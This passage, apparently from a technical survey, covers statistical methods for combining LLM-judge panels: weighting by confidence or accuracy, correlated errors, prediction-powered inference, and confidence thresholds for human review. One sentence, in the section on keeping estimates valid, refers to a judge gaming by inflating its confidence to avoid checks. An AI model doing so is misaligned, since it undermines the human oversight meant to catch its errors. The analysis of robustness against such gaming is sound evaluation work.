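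| Judge | Vote | Reported confidence | Weight from report | Accuracy on long items | Weight from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 99% | 4.60 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 2 | B | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 3 | B | 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 1.10 |

When the weights come from the judges' reported confidence, A wins by 4.60 to 2.20, and the formula gives it a 92% chance of being right. When they come from accuracy on long items, B wins by 2.20 to 0.62. The odds that B is right are then 3 × 3 / (0.65/0.35) = 4.85, a probability of 83%.

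A plain majority vote would also have chosen B. Weights based on strata can overturn a two-to-one vote here only if the lone judge is right on more than 90% of such items, because its odds of being right (0.9/0.1 at 90%) must exceed the other two judges' combined odds of 3 × 3. If judge 1 were right on 95% of short items and the others still on 75%, its vote would outweigh theirs and have a 68% chance of being right.

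The 65% is an average over all of judge 1's verdicts on long items, and the judge's reported confidence may still be informative among them. Suppose those verdicts are right 80% of the time when the reported confidence is 99%. Judge 1's weight then rises to 1.39, and the probability of B falls to 0.69. If the user has enough labels to estimate it, the best value for p is the judge's accuracy among verdicts with the same features and the same reported confidence.

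If the errors in the three estimates are independent, B's lead of 1.58 has a standard error of about 0.87 with 20 labelled long items per judge, and 0.39 with 100. Small samples can also produce absurd weights. A judge that gets four out of four labelled items right has a measured accuracy of 100%, which gives it an infinite weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) avoids this by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each judge's count, so that four out of four gives a weight of ln(5/1) = 1.61 and a judge with no labels gets a weight of zero.

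### Experiments with each kind of weight

Many systems add up the reported confidences instead of their log-odds. In the example, that gives A 0.99 and B 1.50, so B wins. Overconfidence does much less harm with this method, because one judge can't outweigh two others if all three report between 50% and 100%. For the same reason, weighting by confidence this way rarely changes the result of a majority vote. On JudgeBench, Tian and colleagues got 80.00% accuracy both from a plain majority and from votes weighted by stated confidence. A version that gave extra weight to the most decisive reports reached 81.71%, or six more correct pairs out of 350.

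Accuracy rose more, to 86.29%, when another model, Qwen3-235B, read the judges' verdicts, confidence and explanations before deciding. With GPT-4o in that role, accuracy fell to 49.71%, so the explanations help only if the model reading them can tell good ones from bad.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from confidence. GPT-4.1-nano answered each prompt 16 times across eight classification tasks and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Weighting the answers by these ratings beat both majority voting and weighting by three verbal confidence levels. However, all 16 votes came from one model, and in a panel, a 9 from one judge may not mean the same as a 9 from another.

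The best evidence for basing judges' weights on observable features comes from *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Ten judges scored summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, a predictor was trained on text features, such as word count, readability and topic, to estimate whether that judge's score would be close to the human score. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions.

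The system's scores for whether answers were grounded in the documents had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 with human scores (1 means the same ranking). The tau was 0.65 for a regression that gave each judge one fixed weight, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. The system also had the highest average correlation on the other five combinations of task and criterion. The three judges that the paper examines closely all did worse on longer answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash declined most, and the system chose it less often for those answers.

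The gain over fixed weights shows what item features can add when both methods have labels. Some of that gain may come from recognising which dataset an item comes from, since the researchers pooled several datasets for each criterion and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. On completeness, the system beat the best single judge by 0.12 on one dataset but by only 0.01 on another, where results differed by about 0.08 between runs. The predictors transferred only partly to new subject areas.

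No published experiment appears to weight the same panel's votes both by self-reported confidence and by feature strata. Tian and colleagues didn't test features, and Li, Wang and colleagues didn't test stated confidence. Their results don't show which method works better, because the judges, tasks and measures all differ. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* used both signals, but only to correct a single judge.

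### Learning error rates without labels

Measuring every judge in every stratum takes many labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without any. They were working on errors in patient records, but the method applies to any panel. Each judge has a table with one row for each correct verdict and one column for each verdict it can give. A cell holds the probability that the judge gives the column's verdict when the row's verdict is correct. The method works as follows:

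1. Guess the correct verdict on each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's table as if these guesses were right.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each verdict on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Agreement can reveal accuracy because accurate judges agree with each other more often. For two independent judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ on yes-or-no items:

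2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

On long items in the example, judge 1 agrees with each of the others 57.5% of the time, and judges 2 and 3 agree with each other 62.5% of the time. These rates give three equations for the three judges' accuracies, and accuracies of 65%, 75% and 75% solve them. Accuracies of 35%, 25% and 25% fit equally well, because reversing every verdict leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so the user has to assume that the judges are mostly right to choose between the two solutions.

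This assumption can fail within a stratum. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, judges were right far less than half the time when choosing between a correct answer without reasoning and a wrong answer with reasoning. On a stratum of such pairs, the Dawid-Skene method would probably treat the judges' agreement as a sign of accuracy. A few dozen labels would be enough to detect the mistake and weight the votes negatively.

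Giving each judge a separate table of rates in each stratum makes the model more realistic, since accuracy varies with the kind of item, but it leaves fewer items for estimating each rate. A table for a five-point scale has 25 cells, and 300 items average 60 per row. Splitting the items into four equal strata reduces that average to 15, spread across the row's five cells. Partial pooling, which Manggala and colleagues used for calibration, could reduce the problem.

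The extra rates may not always be worth estimating. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tested a separate reliability value for each judge on each evaluation criterion and found that one value per judge was often sufficient. This finding may not apply to item features, however, because a judge could be equally reliable on all criteria but worse on long texts.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces the number of parameters instead. The model assumes that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that:

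P(judge's rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − β_k)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bridge model. The cutoffs β_k describe how strictly the judge uses the scale, and α describes how strongly its ratings follow quality. A judge whose α is near zero gives good and bad items similar ratings, so it has almost no influence on the result. For a five-point scale, the method fits five numbers per judge instead of 25 cells, and it does so without human labels.

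The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings for a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models.

| Benchmark | Items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
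| WMT22 (translation) | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

Dawid-Skene lost most or all of its advantage over the plain average on SummEval and WMT22 when it had only 50 items. Splitting 300 items into six equal strata leaves 50 in each, so a separate table for each stratum could easily do worse than no weighting.

AGORA's advantage depends on the panel. Across 30 random panels of five judges with 50 items, its average correlation was 0.015 to 0.019 higher than Dawid-Skene's but at most 0.008 higher than the plain average's. Its advantage over the plain average was larger when some judges agreed with the rest of the panel much less than others did, which a user can check before collecting any labels.

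Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small models' answers to 1,560 questions. They estimated each model's accuracy from agreement between the models alone, and weights based on these estimates did about as well as weights fitted to labels. Using each model's probabilities for all the options, or the spread of its repeated answers, improved on majority voting by 8.4 percentage points, while weighting the models added 5.5. Information about a model's uncertainty on each question therefore helped more than information about its overall accuracy, although the uncertainty was measured from token probabilities and repeated samples, not from stated confidence.

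### Calibrating a full panel

A user with labels can fit the judges' weights and then correct the combined score. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* gives each judge a log-odds weight based on its labelled verdicts, adds the weighted votes, and recalibrates the total. The recalibration can include item features such as topic, but this adjusts the combined score for each topic without changing the judges' relative weights. The method therefore couldn't account for judge 1 being weak on long items and strong on short ones.

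Li compared the full panel with its five most accurate judges on four benchmarks, using panels of 38 to 174 judges. The measure was log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the correct verdict. The full panel had a lower loss on all four benchmarks, for example 0.016 against 0.019 on JudgeBench and 0.006 against 0.013 on RewardBench 2. Without the final recalibration, dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy.

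The theory supports keeping weak judges if the user knows how reliable they are. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the user can reverse its votes. In theory, adding a judge can't worsen the best possible forecast.

However, the reported losses are surprisingly low. A wrong verdict adds at least ln 2, or 0.69, to the total, so a log loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench means at most 2.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Tian and colleagues got 80% accuracy from majority voting on the same benchmark, and 86% from their best method. Different judges might explain part of this difference, but the gap is large enough that the result needs independent replication.

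### When judges make the same mistakes

All the weights so far assume independent errors. Suppose that judges 2 and 3 are each still right on 75% of long items, but are both wrong on 15% of them, instead of the 6% expected from independent judges. They are then both right on 65%. When both vote for B, their votes multiply the odds of B by 65/15 = 4.3 instead of 9, and the probability of B in the example falls from 0.83 to 0.70.

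Learning the error rates from agreement makes this worse. Judges 2 and 3 now agree on 80% of long items. Solving the agreement equations as if this agreement came from accuracy gives an estimated accuracy of 89% for each of them and 60% for judge 1. Combining the votes with these estimates gives B a 98% chance of being right, but the true chance is 70%.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that assuming the judges are independent can reverse the best verdict, even when the user knows each judge's accuracy exactly. If the judges depend on each other in the same way whichever verdict is correct, a weighted vote is still the best rule, but its weights differ from those used under independence. Otherwise, the best rule also has to consider which pairs of judges agree.

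Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly judges' errors are related. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets ask about inferences between sentences, such as whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and take the majority of 100 human labels as the truth. The fourth is RewardBench. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their number of effective votes is:

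effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On the first dataset, MNLI, ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes. The table compares the accuracy of several ways of combining the judges' votes. The last column gives the simulated accuracy of a majority vote by independent judges with the same error rates.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority | Dawid-Skene | Weighted by accuracy | Best single judge | Independent judges |
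|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent judges. Giving all the weight to the best judge, which is also a way of weighting votes, would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying that judge requires labels, but so did the accuracy weights. The data therefore don't fully support Kohli's conclusion that the problem lies in the judges and not in the method of combining them.

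Accuracy weighting also had little chance to help on MNLI, because every judge there was correct between 64% and 72% of the time. If we treat the task as a choice between two verdicts, their log-odds weights would range from 0.59 to 0.94. Even if the five least accurate judges opposed the four most accurate, the two sides' total weights would be almost equal. Kohli didn't test weights that vary by stratum, which could differ more.

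In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found weaker dependence in a panel of ten judges (five small open-weight models with two prompts each). The average error correlation was 0.21, which gives 3.5 effective votes. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone.

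Mixing six frontier judges with five weaker ones raised the number of effective votes to 3.8, but the majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. Every vote counted equally, so the weaker judges reduced the influence of the stronger ones. Weighting votes by accuracy might have helped here, since the judges differed far more than on MNLI.

### Why grouping leaves shared errors in place

Grouping items by observable features removes the part of the correlation between judges' errors that comes from some groups being harder than others, and this part can be small. Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of short items and 60% of long ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If half the items are long, the overall correlation between their errors is only 0.12. Kohli divided the MNLI items into three difficulty levels based on how much the human annotators disagreed, and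 these levels explained 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Ten levels explained 13.5%. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for item difficulty, the error correlation between frontier judges stayed at 0.47 on RewardBench and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on a safety dataset.

Stated confidence reflects a sense of difficulty that models largely share, so judges may also be overconfident on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some evidence of this from a health benchmark, where it checked how often three language models repeated the errors of another judge, Jev. Across all of Jev's errors, 56% of the models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with 28% expected if the judges were independent. On 12 errors that Jev had made with high confidence, 32 of the 36 verdicts repeated its answer, compared with an expected 10. Weighting votes by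 confidence would count most of these 12 errors four times, once for each judge, at close to full weight.

If every judge votes for the wrong verdict, positive weights cannot change the result and can only lower the probability attached to it. Labelled strata could reverse the verdict if the judges were wrong more than half the time on that kind of item, but such strata are probably rare. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Those 29 errors were about a tenth of the panel's total. Most of the rest were on split votes, where better weights could in principle change the result.

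Discounting votes from judges that tend to err together doesn't reliably help. Hossain and colleagues tested one rule that did this and another that counted only support from outside a group of vulnerable judges. The second rule helped when they deliberately created errors concentrated in such a group, but neither rule beat a plain majority vote on eight factuality datasets.

### Looking for unanimous mistakes

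Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, leave the verdict alone and estimate the risk that it is wrong. Their method, SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk), needs no correctness labels. It starts from each judge's token probabilities for the two possible verdicts. A statistical model then separates the panel's shared preference on the item from each judge's habits and from the effects of changes to the prompt. SCUR combines three signals:

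- **Uncertainty** is high when the panel's average preference is close to 50%.
- **Mismatch** is high when a judge's probabilities differ from what the other judges' answers predict, or when the judge itself is unsure.
- **Sensitivity** is high when the model expects verdicts to shift under changes such as swapping the order of the answers or making the rubric stricter.

Each signal becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, relative to other unlabelled items. The risk score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the three values of 1 − z, so one extreme signal is enough to make the score high. All the judges chose the wrong answer on one Chatbot Arena item. Its uncertainty was at the 65th percentile and its mismatch at the 48th, but its sensitivity was at the very top, so its risk score was 0.967.

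Across five benchmarks, SCUR had an average AUROC of 0.702 for detecting wrong majority verdicts, compared with 0.673 for the best simpler method, which was based on the panel's average probability. On Chatbot Arena, 34.3% of all majority verdicts were wrong. The error rate was 19.5% in the half that SCUR rated safest and 22.9% in the half that the simpler method rated safest. On HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, these two rates were almost equal, at 7.9% and 8.1%.

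SCUR also had the highest average AUROC on all five benchmarks when Ba and colleagues kept only items on which at least 80% of the judges agreed. These items include four-to-one votes, so this is a weaker test than requiring unanimity. Two of the benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items.

The method is limited by its need for token probabilities, which several of the newest models don't supply. Measuring sensitivity also requires extra calls to every judge. On two benchmarks, the researchers ran each judge under six conditions per item. HaluEval and MMLU had no altered prompts, so SCUR had no sensitivity signal there.

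Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when the judges share systematic errors. If every judge has the same misconception, swapping the answers or tightening the rubric may not change their verdict, and SCUR will then rate the wrong verdict as safe.

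## Effects on estimated averages and on what goes to human review

Human labels can reveal mistakes that every judge on a panel shares. A few hundred labels can correct an average over thousands of verdicts, such as the share of students who got a question right, though they don't show which unlabelled verdicts are wrong. A poor grouping therefore makes an estimated average less precise, but when users accept or reject verdicts individually, it leads them to accept some that are wrong.

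### Correcting an average with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's scores on many items with human labels on a few. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the simplest version, which statisticians call the difference estimate. Let f be the judge's score for an item and y the human label. Then:

estimated mean = (average of f over many unlabelled items) + (average of y − f over the labelled items)

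Suppose a model judge accepts 70% of 5,000 answers. On 100 other answers that people also marked, the judge accepts 69% and people accept 72%. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points to the judge's 70% gives an estimate that people would accept 73% of the 5,000 answers.

The estimate stays valid when the judge is biased because the bias enters both terms with opposite signs. If the judge is 3 points too strict on average, the first term is 3 points too low and the correction adds back 3 points on average. This holds for a bias of any size, as long as the labelled items are a random sample from the same population as the rest.

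A better judge makes the estimate more precise. With N unlabelled and n labelled items, the variance is:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

With thousands of unlabelled items the first term is tiny, so the judge is useful if y − f varies less than y does. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the judge is wrong on 20% of all answers, equally often in each direction. The human labels have a variance of 0.25. The difference y − f is zero on 80% of the items and plus or minus 1 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20. The user therefore needs 20% fewer human labels for the same precision.

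Multiplying f by a weight λ in both terms makes the estimate more precise. The bias still cancels, and the best weight is Cov(y, f)/Var(f), which is 0.6 here. The variance falls to 0.16, so 100 labels with the judge give the same precision as 156 labels alone. With a well-chosen weight, a bad judge does no harm, because a weight of zero ignores it.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the variance formula to plan how many human labels to collect. If R² is the squared correlation between human labels and the judge's predictions of them, using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most the fraction R², however many items it scores. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judged items, 65 human labels give the same precision as 200 labels alone. With an R² of 0.1, judging more items saves very few labels. Matching the precision of 100 labels takes 95 labels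 with 200 judged items and 92 with 400.

### A correction for each stratum

One correction for all items wastes information if the judge is too lenient on some kinds of item and too strict on others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, estimate a separate correction and weight in each stratum. If stratum k contains a share w_k of the items:

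estimated mean = sum over k of w_k × [λ_k × (average of f in k) + (average of y − λ_k f over labelled items in k)]

Fisch and colleagues prove that the strata never increase the variance in large samples if labels are spread in proportion to stratum size and every stratum has the same weight. Choosing the weight and the number of labels separately for each stratum can reduce the variance further.

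Suppose half of the answers are short, and a judge is wrong on 20% of the short answers and 20% of the long ones. Its errors are all too lenient on short answers and all too strict on long ones. The variance of y − f, the human label minus the judge's, is 0.20 over all items but 0.16 within each length, so stratifying by length gives the same precision with a fifth fewer human labels. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) show more generally that a good stratum contains items on which the judge makes similar errors, even if the human labels within it vary widely. Their proof allows strata based on any observed property of the text or on the judge's own scores.

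In experiments on real data, Fisch and colleagues used ten strata based on the judge's scores. On Seahorse, a set of summaries that people had checked against the source documents, 300 human labels combined with the judge's scores gave a confidence interval about as narrow as 600 human labels alone. The strata account for only part of this gain, because prediction-powered inference without strata also beat human labels alone.

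These results don't show whether input features would have made better strata. The judge's score also differs somewhat from its confidence, since scores of 0.02 and 0.98 represent equal confidence in opposite verdicts but fall into different strata. A successor, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), again forms strata from the judge's confidence.

Kim instead considers strata based on the quality being rated, which the user knows without asking the judge. The idea comes from a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. Kim calculates that giving the strata different shares of the labels reduces the number of labels needed by up to 12.9% when R² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other. The reduction is barely 2% when the R² values are 0.6 and 0.3.

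Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, come closest to a direct comparison. One of their datasets, HelpSteer3, has 2,017 pairs of answers in four task groups. They sampled a quarter of the pairs for human labels, either within the task groups alone or within ten score bins in each group. Adding the bins cut the mean squared error of the estimated average by 38% for a Qwen judge, whose scores came from probabilities written in its reply, and by 30% for a Mistral judge, whose scores came from token probabilities. Randomly shuffling the scores removed the gain, so it came from the information in the scores and not from dividing the pairs more finely.

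Stated probabilities can therefore add a lot to an observable grouping by task. To find out whether score bins or task groups work better alone, a study would also have to test the score bins without the task groups.

Liu and colleagues also found that strata and corrections largely use the same information. Once they had sampled proportionally from ten score bins, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1–5%. A user could therefore skip the correction and take a weighted average of the human labels. Adding bins can also make the average less accurate. With 100 labels, using ten bins in each of the four HelpSteer3 groups left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each, and using five bins per group gave a more accurate average.

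### Letting confidence choose what people label

Confidence can also decide how likely each item is to get a human label. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, call this confidence-driven inference. It works as follows:

1. A language model labels every text. In a second prompt, it states the probability that its label is right.
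2. People label a first batch. A small statistical model learns from these labels how large the language model's error tends to be at each level of stated confidence.
3. Each remaining text gets a chance π of human labelling, in proportion to the square root of its predicted squared error.
4. As more labels arrive, the user updates the predictions from time to time.

For a mean, the estimate is the average over all texts of:

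λf + (y − λf) × (1/π if a person labelled the text, 0 if not)

A text with a one-in-ten chance of human labelling counts ten times in the correction if it is selected. This makes up for the nine similar texts that nobody checked, so oversampling doubtful texts doesn't bias the average.

Gligorić and colleagues tested GPT-4o on five quantities from social science. The table shows the gain in effective sample size with 500 human labels, compared with using the human labels alone. The last column gives the result when every text was equally likely to be labelled by a human and GPT-4o's labels had full weight.

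| Quantity estimated | Confidence-driven | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of words like "we" on perceived politeness | +319% | −8% |
| Link between words like "proven" and agreement that global warming is serious | +103% | +14% |
| Share of left-leaning news articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning news articles | +64% | +61% |

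Confidence accounts for only part of the largest gain. In the two politeness tasks, the chance of human labelling also depended on whether the text contained the words being studied, an observable feature of the input. The confidence-driven method also tuned the weight λ, while the method in the last column did not. In the last two rows, the only ones that estimate a simple average, confidence and tuning together raised the effective sample from about 603 to 650 and from about 806 to 819. These increases are much smaller than the headline gains.

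Using the model's labels without correction was risky. GPT-4o agreed with people most on the global-warming task, but using its labels alone there produced an estimated link in the wrong direction.

### Dividing 300 labels between two strata

Under both methods, the number of labels in a stratum should be proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of y − λf within it.

In this example, the judge's error rates are 5% and 30% in two equally large strata, errors are equally likely in both directions, λ is 1, and the user can collect 300 labels. As in the earlier example, the variance of y − f equals the error rate, so the standard deviations are √0.05 = 0.224 and √0.30 = 0.548. The reliable stratum should therefore get 300 × 0.224/(0.224 + 0.548), or about 87 labels, and the other about 213. The variance of the estimated average is 0.25 × (0.05/n₁ + 0.30/n₂), where n₁ and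 n₂ are the numbers of labels in the reliable and less reliable strata.

| Labels in the reliable and unreliable strata | Standard error | Variance compared with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 2.4 points | 100% |
| 87 and 213 | 2.2 points | 85% |
| 43 and 257 | 2.4 points | 100% |
| 213 and 87 | 3.0 points | 158% |

The best split cuts the variance by 15%, about as much as adding 53 labels would. Dividing the labels in proportion to the error rates themselves (third row) is no better than an even split. Confusing the two strata (last row) leaves the estimate unbiased but makes it less precise than if the user had ignored the difference between them.

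The arithmetic is the same whether items are grouped by text length or by the judge's confidence. In the earlier four-cell example, either grouping gives error rates of 15% and 35%. If the judge's errors are equally likely in both directions, the best split of human labels between the two groups cuts the variance of the estimated average by 4%. Using all four cells, with error rates of 5%, 25%, 25% and 45%, cuts it by 10%. These figures assume that the user already knows the error rates.

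Guessing the rates from the judge's own uncertainty can make the estimate more or less accurate. Liu and colleagues did this for 19 question-answering systems, using an automatic score for whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They used the human average without a correction, so the labels had to go where the human verdicts varied most. The mean squared error was lower than when labelling the same share of every stratum for 13 systems and higher for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

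In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5. But people accepted only 77% of the answers in that stratum, and its contribution to the variance rose more than sixfold. Making the scores more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while making them less confident reduced it in 20.

Better estimates of the averages can also lead to worse choices between systems. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling identified the best of the 19 systems 99.1% of the time. Allocation based on the scores improved the estimated averages of most systems but identified the best one only 97.2% of the time.

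### What keeps the estimates valid

Bad confidence scores can't bias these estimates because the items people label are still chosen at random. A judge that inflates its confidence to avoid checks, as in the earlier section on gaming, can therefore only make the average less precise. Gligorić and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to GPT-4o's confidence. The gain in effective sample size shrank, but the 90% confidence intervals still contained the correct value about 90% of the time or more. Tuning λ stops bad model labels from reducing precision, but if bad confidence scores lead people to label the wrong texts, the estimate can still be less precise than one from an ordinary random sample of human labels.

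The protection depends on every item having a known, non-zero chance of getting a human label. Suppose a lecturer re-marks the 300 least confident of 1,000 marks and accepts the other 700 unchecked. If 5% of those 700 are wrong, all in the student's favour, the average stays 3.5 points too high however carefully the lecturer re-marks the 300. Also re-marking a random 70 of the 700 and counting each correction ten times removes the bias, but the estimated average then has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

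The human labels must also measure what the user wants to know, and the population mustn't change between labelling and use. The confidence intervals are approximations for large samples, so they can be misleading when some strata have only a few labels.

Setting quotas from pilot labels can bias the estimated average. If a stratum's pilot happens to contain no errors, a simple allocation rule will assign few further labels there, and the pilot will dominate that stratum's average. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used pilot labels to set the remaining quotas, then averaged all the labels. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value only 75–91% of the time, depending on the system. When they set the quotas from the automatic scores alone, the intervals contained it 94–95% of the time. An unbiased way of combining the two rounds exists, but it was less precise in these tests.

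### Accepting or escalating a single verdict

An accurate class average doesn't help a student whose answer the judge wrongly rejected. To decide which individual verdicts to trust, users often accept those above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with Jev, the judge whose confident errors other models often repeated. Jev returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, so it is not a self-report. Verdicts with confidence below the threshold went to GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per judgement. The researchers showed Jev each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its probabilities.

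The threshold was set at 90% using 96 labelled pairs, then tested on 1,610 new ones. Jev's confidence met the threshold on 68.5% of the new pairs, and the remaining 31.5% contained 85% of its errors. The combined system of Jev and GPT-6 was right on 93.4% of the pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. It could beat GPT-6, the stronger judge, because Jev was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

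The study didn't escalate verdicts to people, but its figures show how much human review could help. Jev alone was wrong on 9.1% of the pairs. If reviewers corrected every error among the escalated verdicts, about 1.4% of all verdicts would still be wrong, compared with about 6.2% if they reviewed the same number of verdicts at random. A stronger model can't match these reviewers when it shares the first judge's errors, and on JudgeBench, GPT-6 repeated 15 of Jev's 75 errors.

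### One threshold, several error rates

The same 90% threshold let through very different shares of errors in different groups:

| Pairs judged | Errors among verdicts with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1.8% |
| JudgeBench | 5.7% |
| RM-Bench, better answer more elaborately written | 1.5% |
| RM-Bench, worse answer more elaborately written | 7.9% |

A user can tell which kind of task an item belongs to, but for the last two groups the user can see only which answer the judge chose, as with GPT-4o and informative answers earlier. If these two groups were equally common among the accepted verdicts, about 7% of Jev's verdicts for the more elaborate answer would be wrong, compared with under 2% of those for the plainer one. A different mix of pairs would change these rates.

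An invented example shows how separate thresholds help. Suppose each cell contains 100 verdicts, with these accuracies:

| Reported confidence | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 70% | 80% | 60% |

With a confidence threshold of 90% for all answers, the lecturer accepts 400 verdicts. Of these, 3% of the short-answer verdicts and 11% of the long-answer verdicts are wrong, which makes 28 errors. With a threshold of 80% for short answers and 99% for long ones, the lecturer still accepts 400 verdicts, but only 22 are wrong, and the error rates are 5.3% for short answers and 6% for long ones. The number of errors falls because the lecturer swaps long-answer verdicts that are right 84% of the time for short-answer verdicts that are right 90% of the time. Recalibrating confidence within each length and accepting every verdict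 that is at least 90% likely to be right gives the same result.

Equalising error rates and minimising total errors are different goals, although the two thresholds here serve both. A user who needs every group's error rate to stay within a limit should check each group separately.

### Labels for setting thresholds

A threshold that works on a mixed sample can fail on one part of it. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, their rule gave a threshold of 70%. On new RewardBench pairs, the combined system was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone, but on JudgeBench it was 4.8 points less accurate. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

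Their recommended procedure is more cautious. For each possible threshold, the user scores every labelled item as −1 if only the stronger judge is right, +1 if only the combined system is right, and 0 otherwise. With a mean score d, a standard deviation s and n items, the user picks the lowest threshold for which:

d − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

The cautious rule requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. In simulations, choosing by the mean alone lost more than two points 40–50% of the time. The cautious rule reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels, and separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced it to 0.6%.

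The rule is weak when the labelled items show no differences, because s is then zero and the estimate isn't pessimistic. A threshold that makes the system worse on 2% of items and better on none would still show no loss in 100 labelled items about 13% of the time.

Li and colleagues then ran the procedure on two new sets of difficult pairs, with 100 labels for each, and it set thresholds of 95% and 99%. On 570 further pairs, the combined system was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 on both sets, but it escalated 68% of one and 89% of the other. It cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6. The old threshold of 90% would have reduced that to 62% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The separate thresholds were therefore safer in theory, but this test was too small to show they were needed.

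Guaranteeing an error rate in each stratum takes more labels than matching another judge on average. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the accepted verdicts in a stratum are wrong, a user needs to label at least 59 of them, and 59 is enough only if all are right. Ten strata would need at least 590 labels. If a stratum's true error rate is 2%, a sample of 59 has only about a 30% chance of containing no errors, so a user should plan for a larger sample.

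Another approach gives a range of scores instead of accepting or rejecting one. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used labelled summaries to build sets of scores from 1 to 5 that contain the human score with a chosen probability. They treat a wide set as a sign of an unreliable judgement. The width depended more on the criterion than on the judge. The sets contained about 3.0 of the five scores for relevance and 3.9 for coherence, but 4.9 for fluency and consistency, where they ruled out almost nothing. The chosen probability holds on average over items, so a user who needs it to hold for a particular kind of text has to build the sets from labelled examples of that kind.

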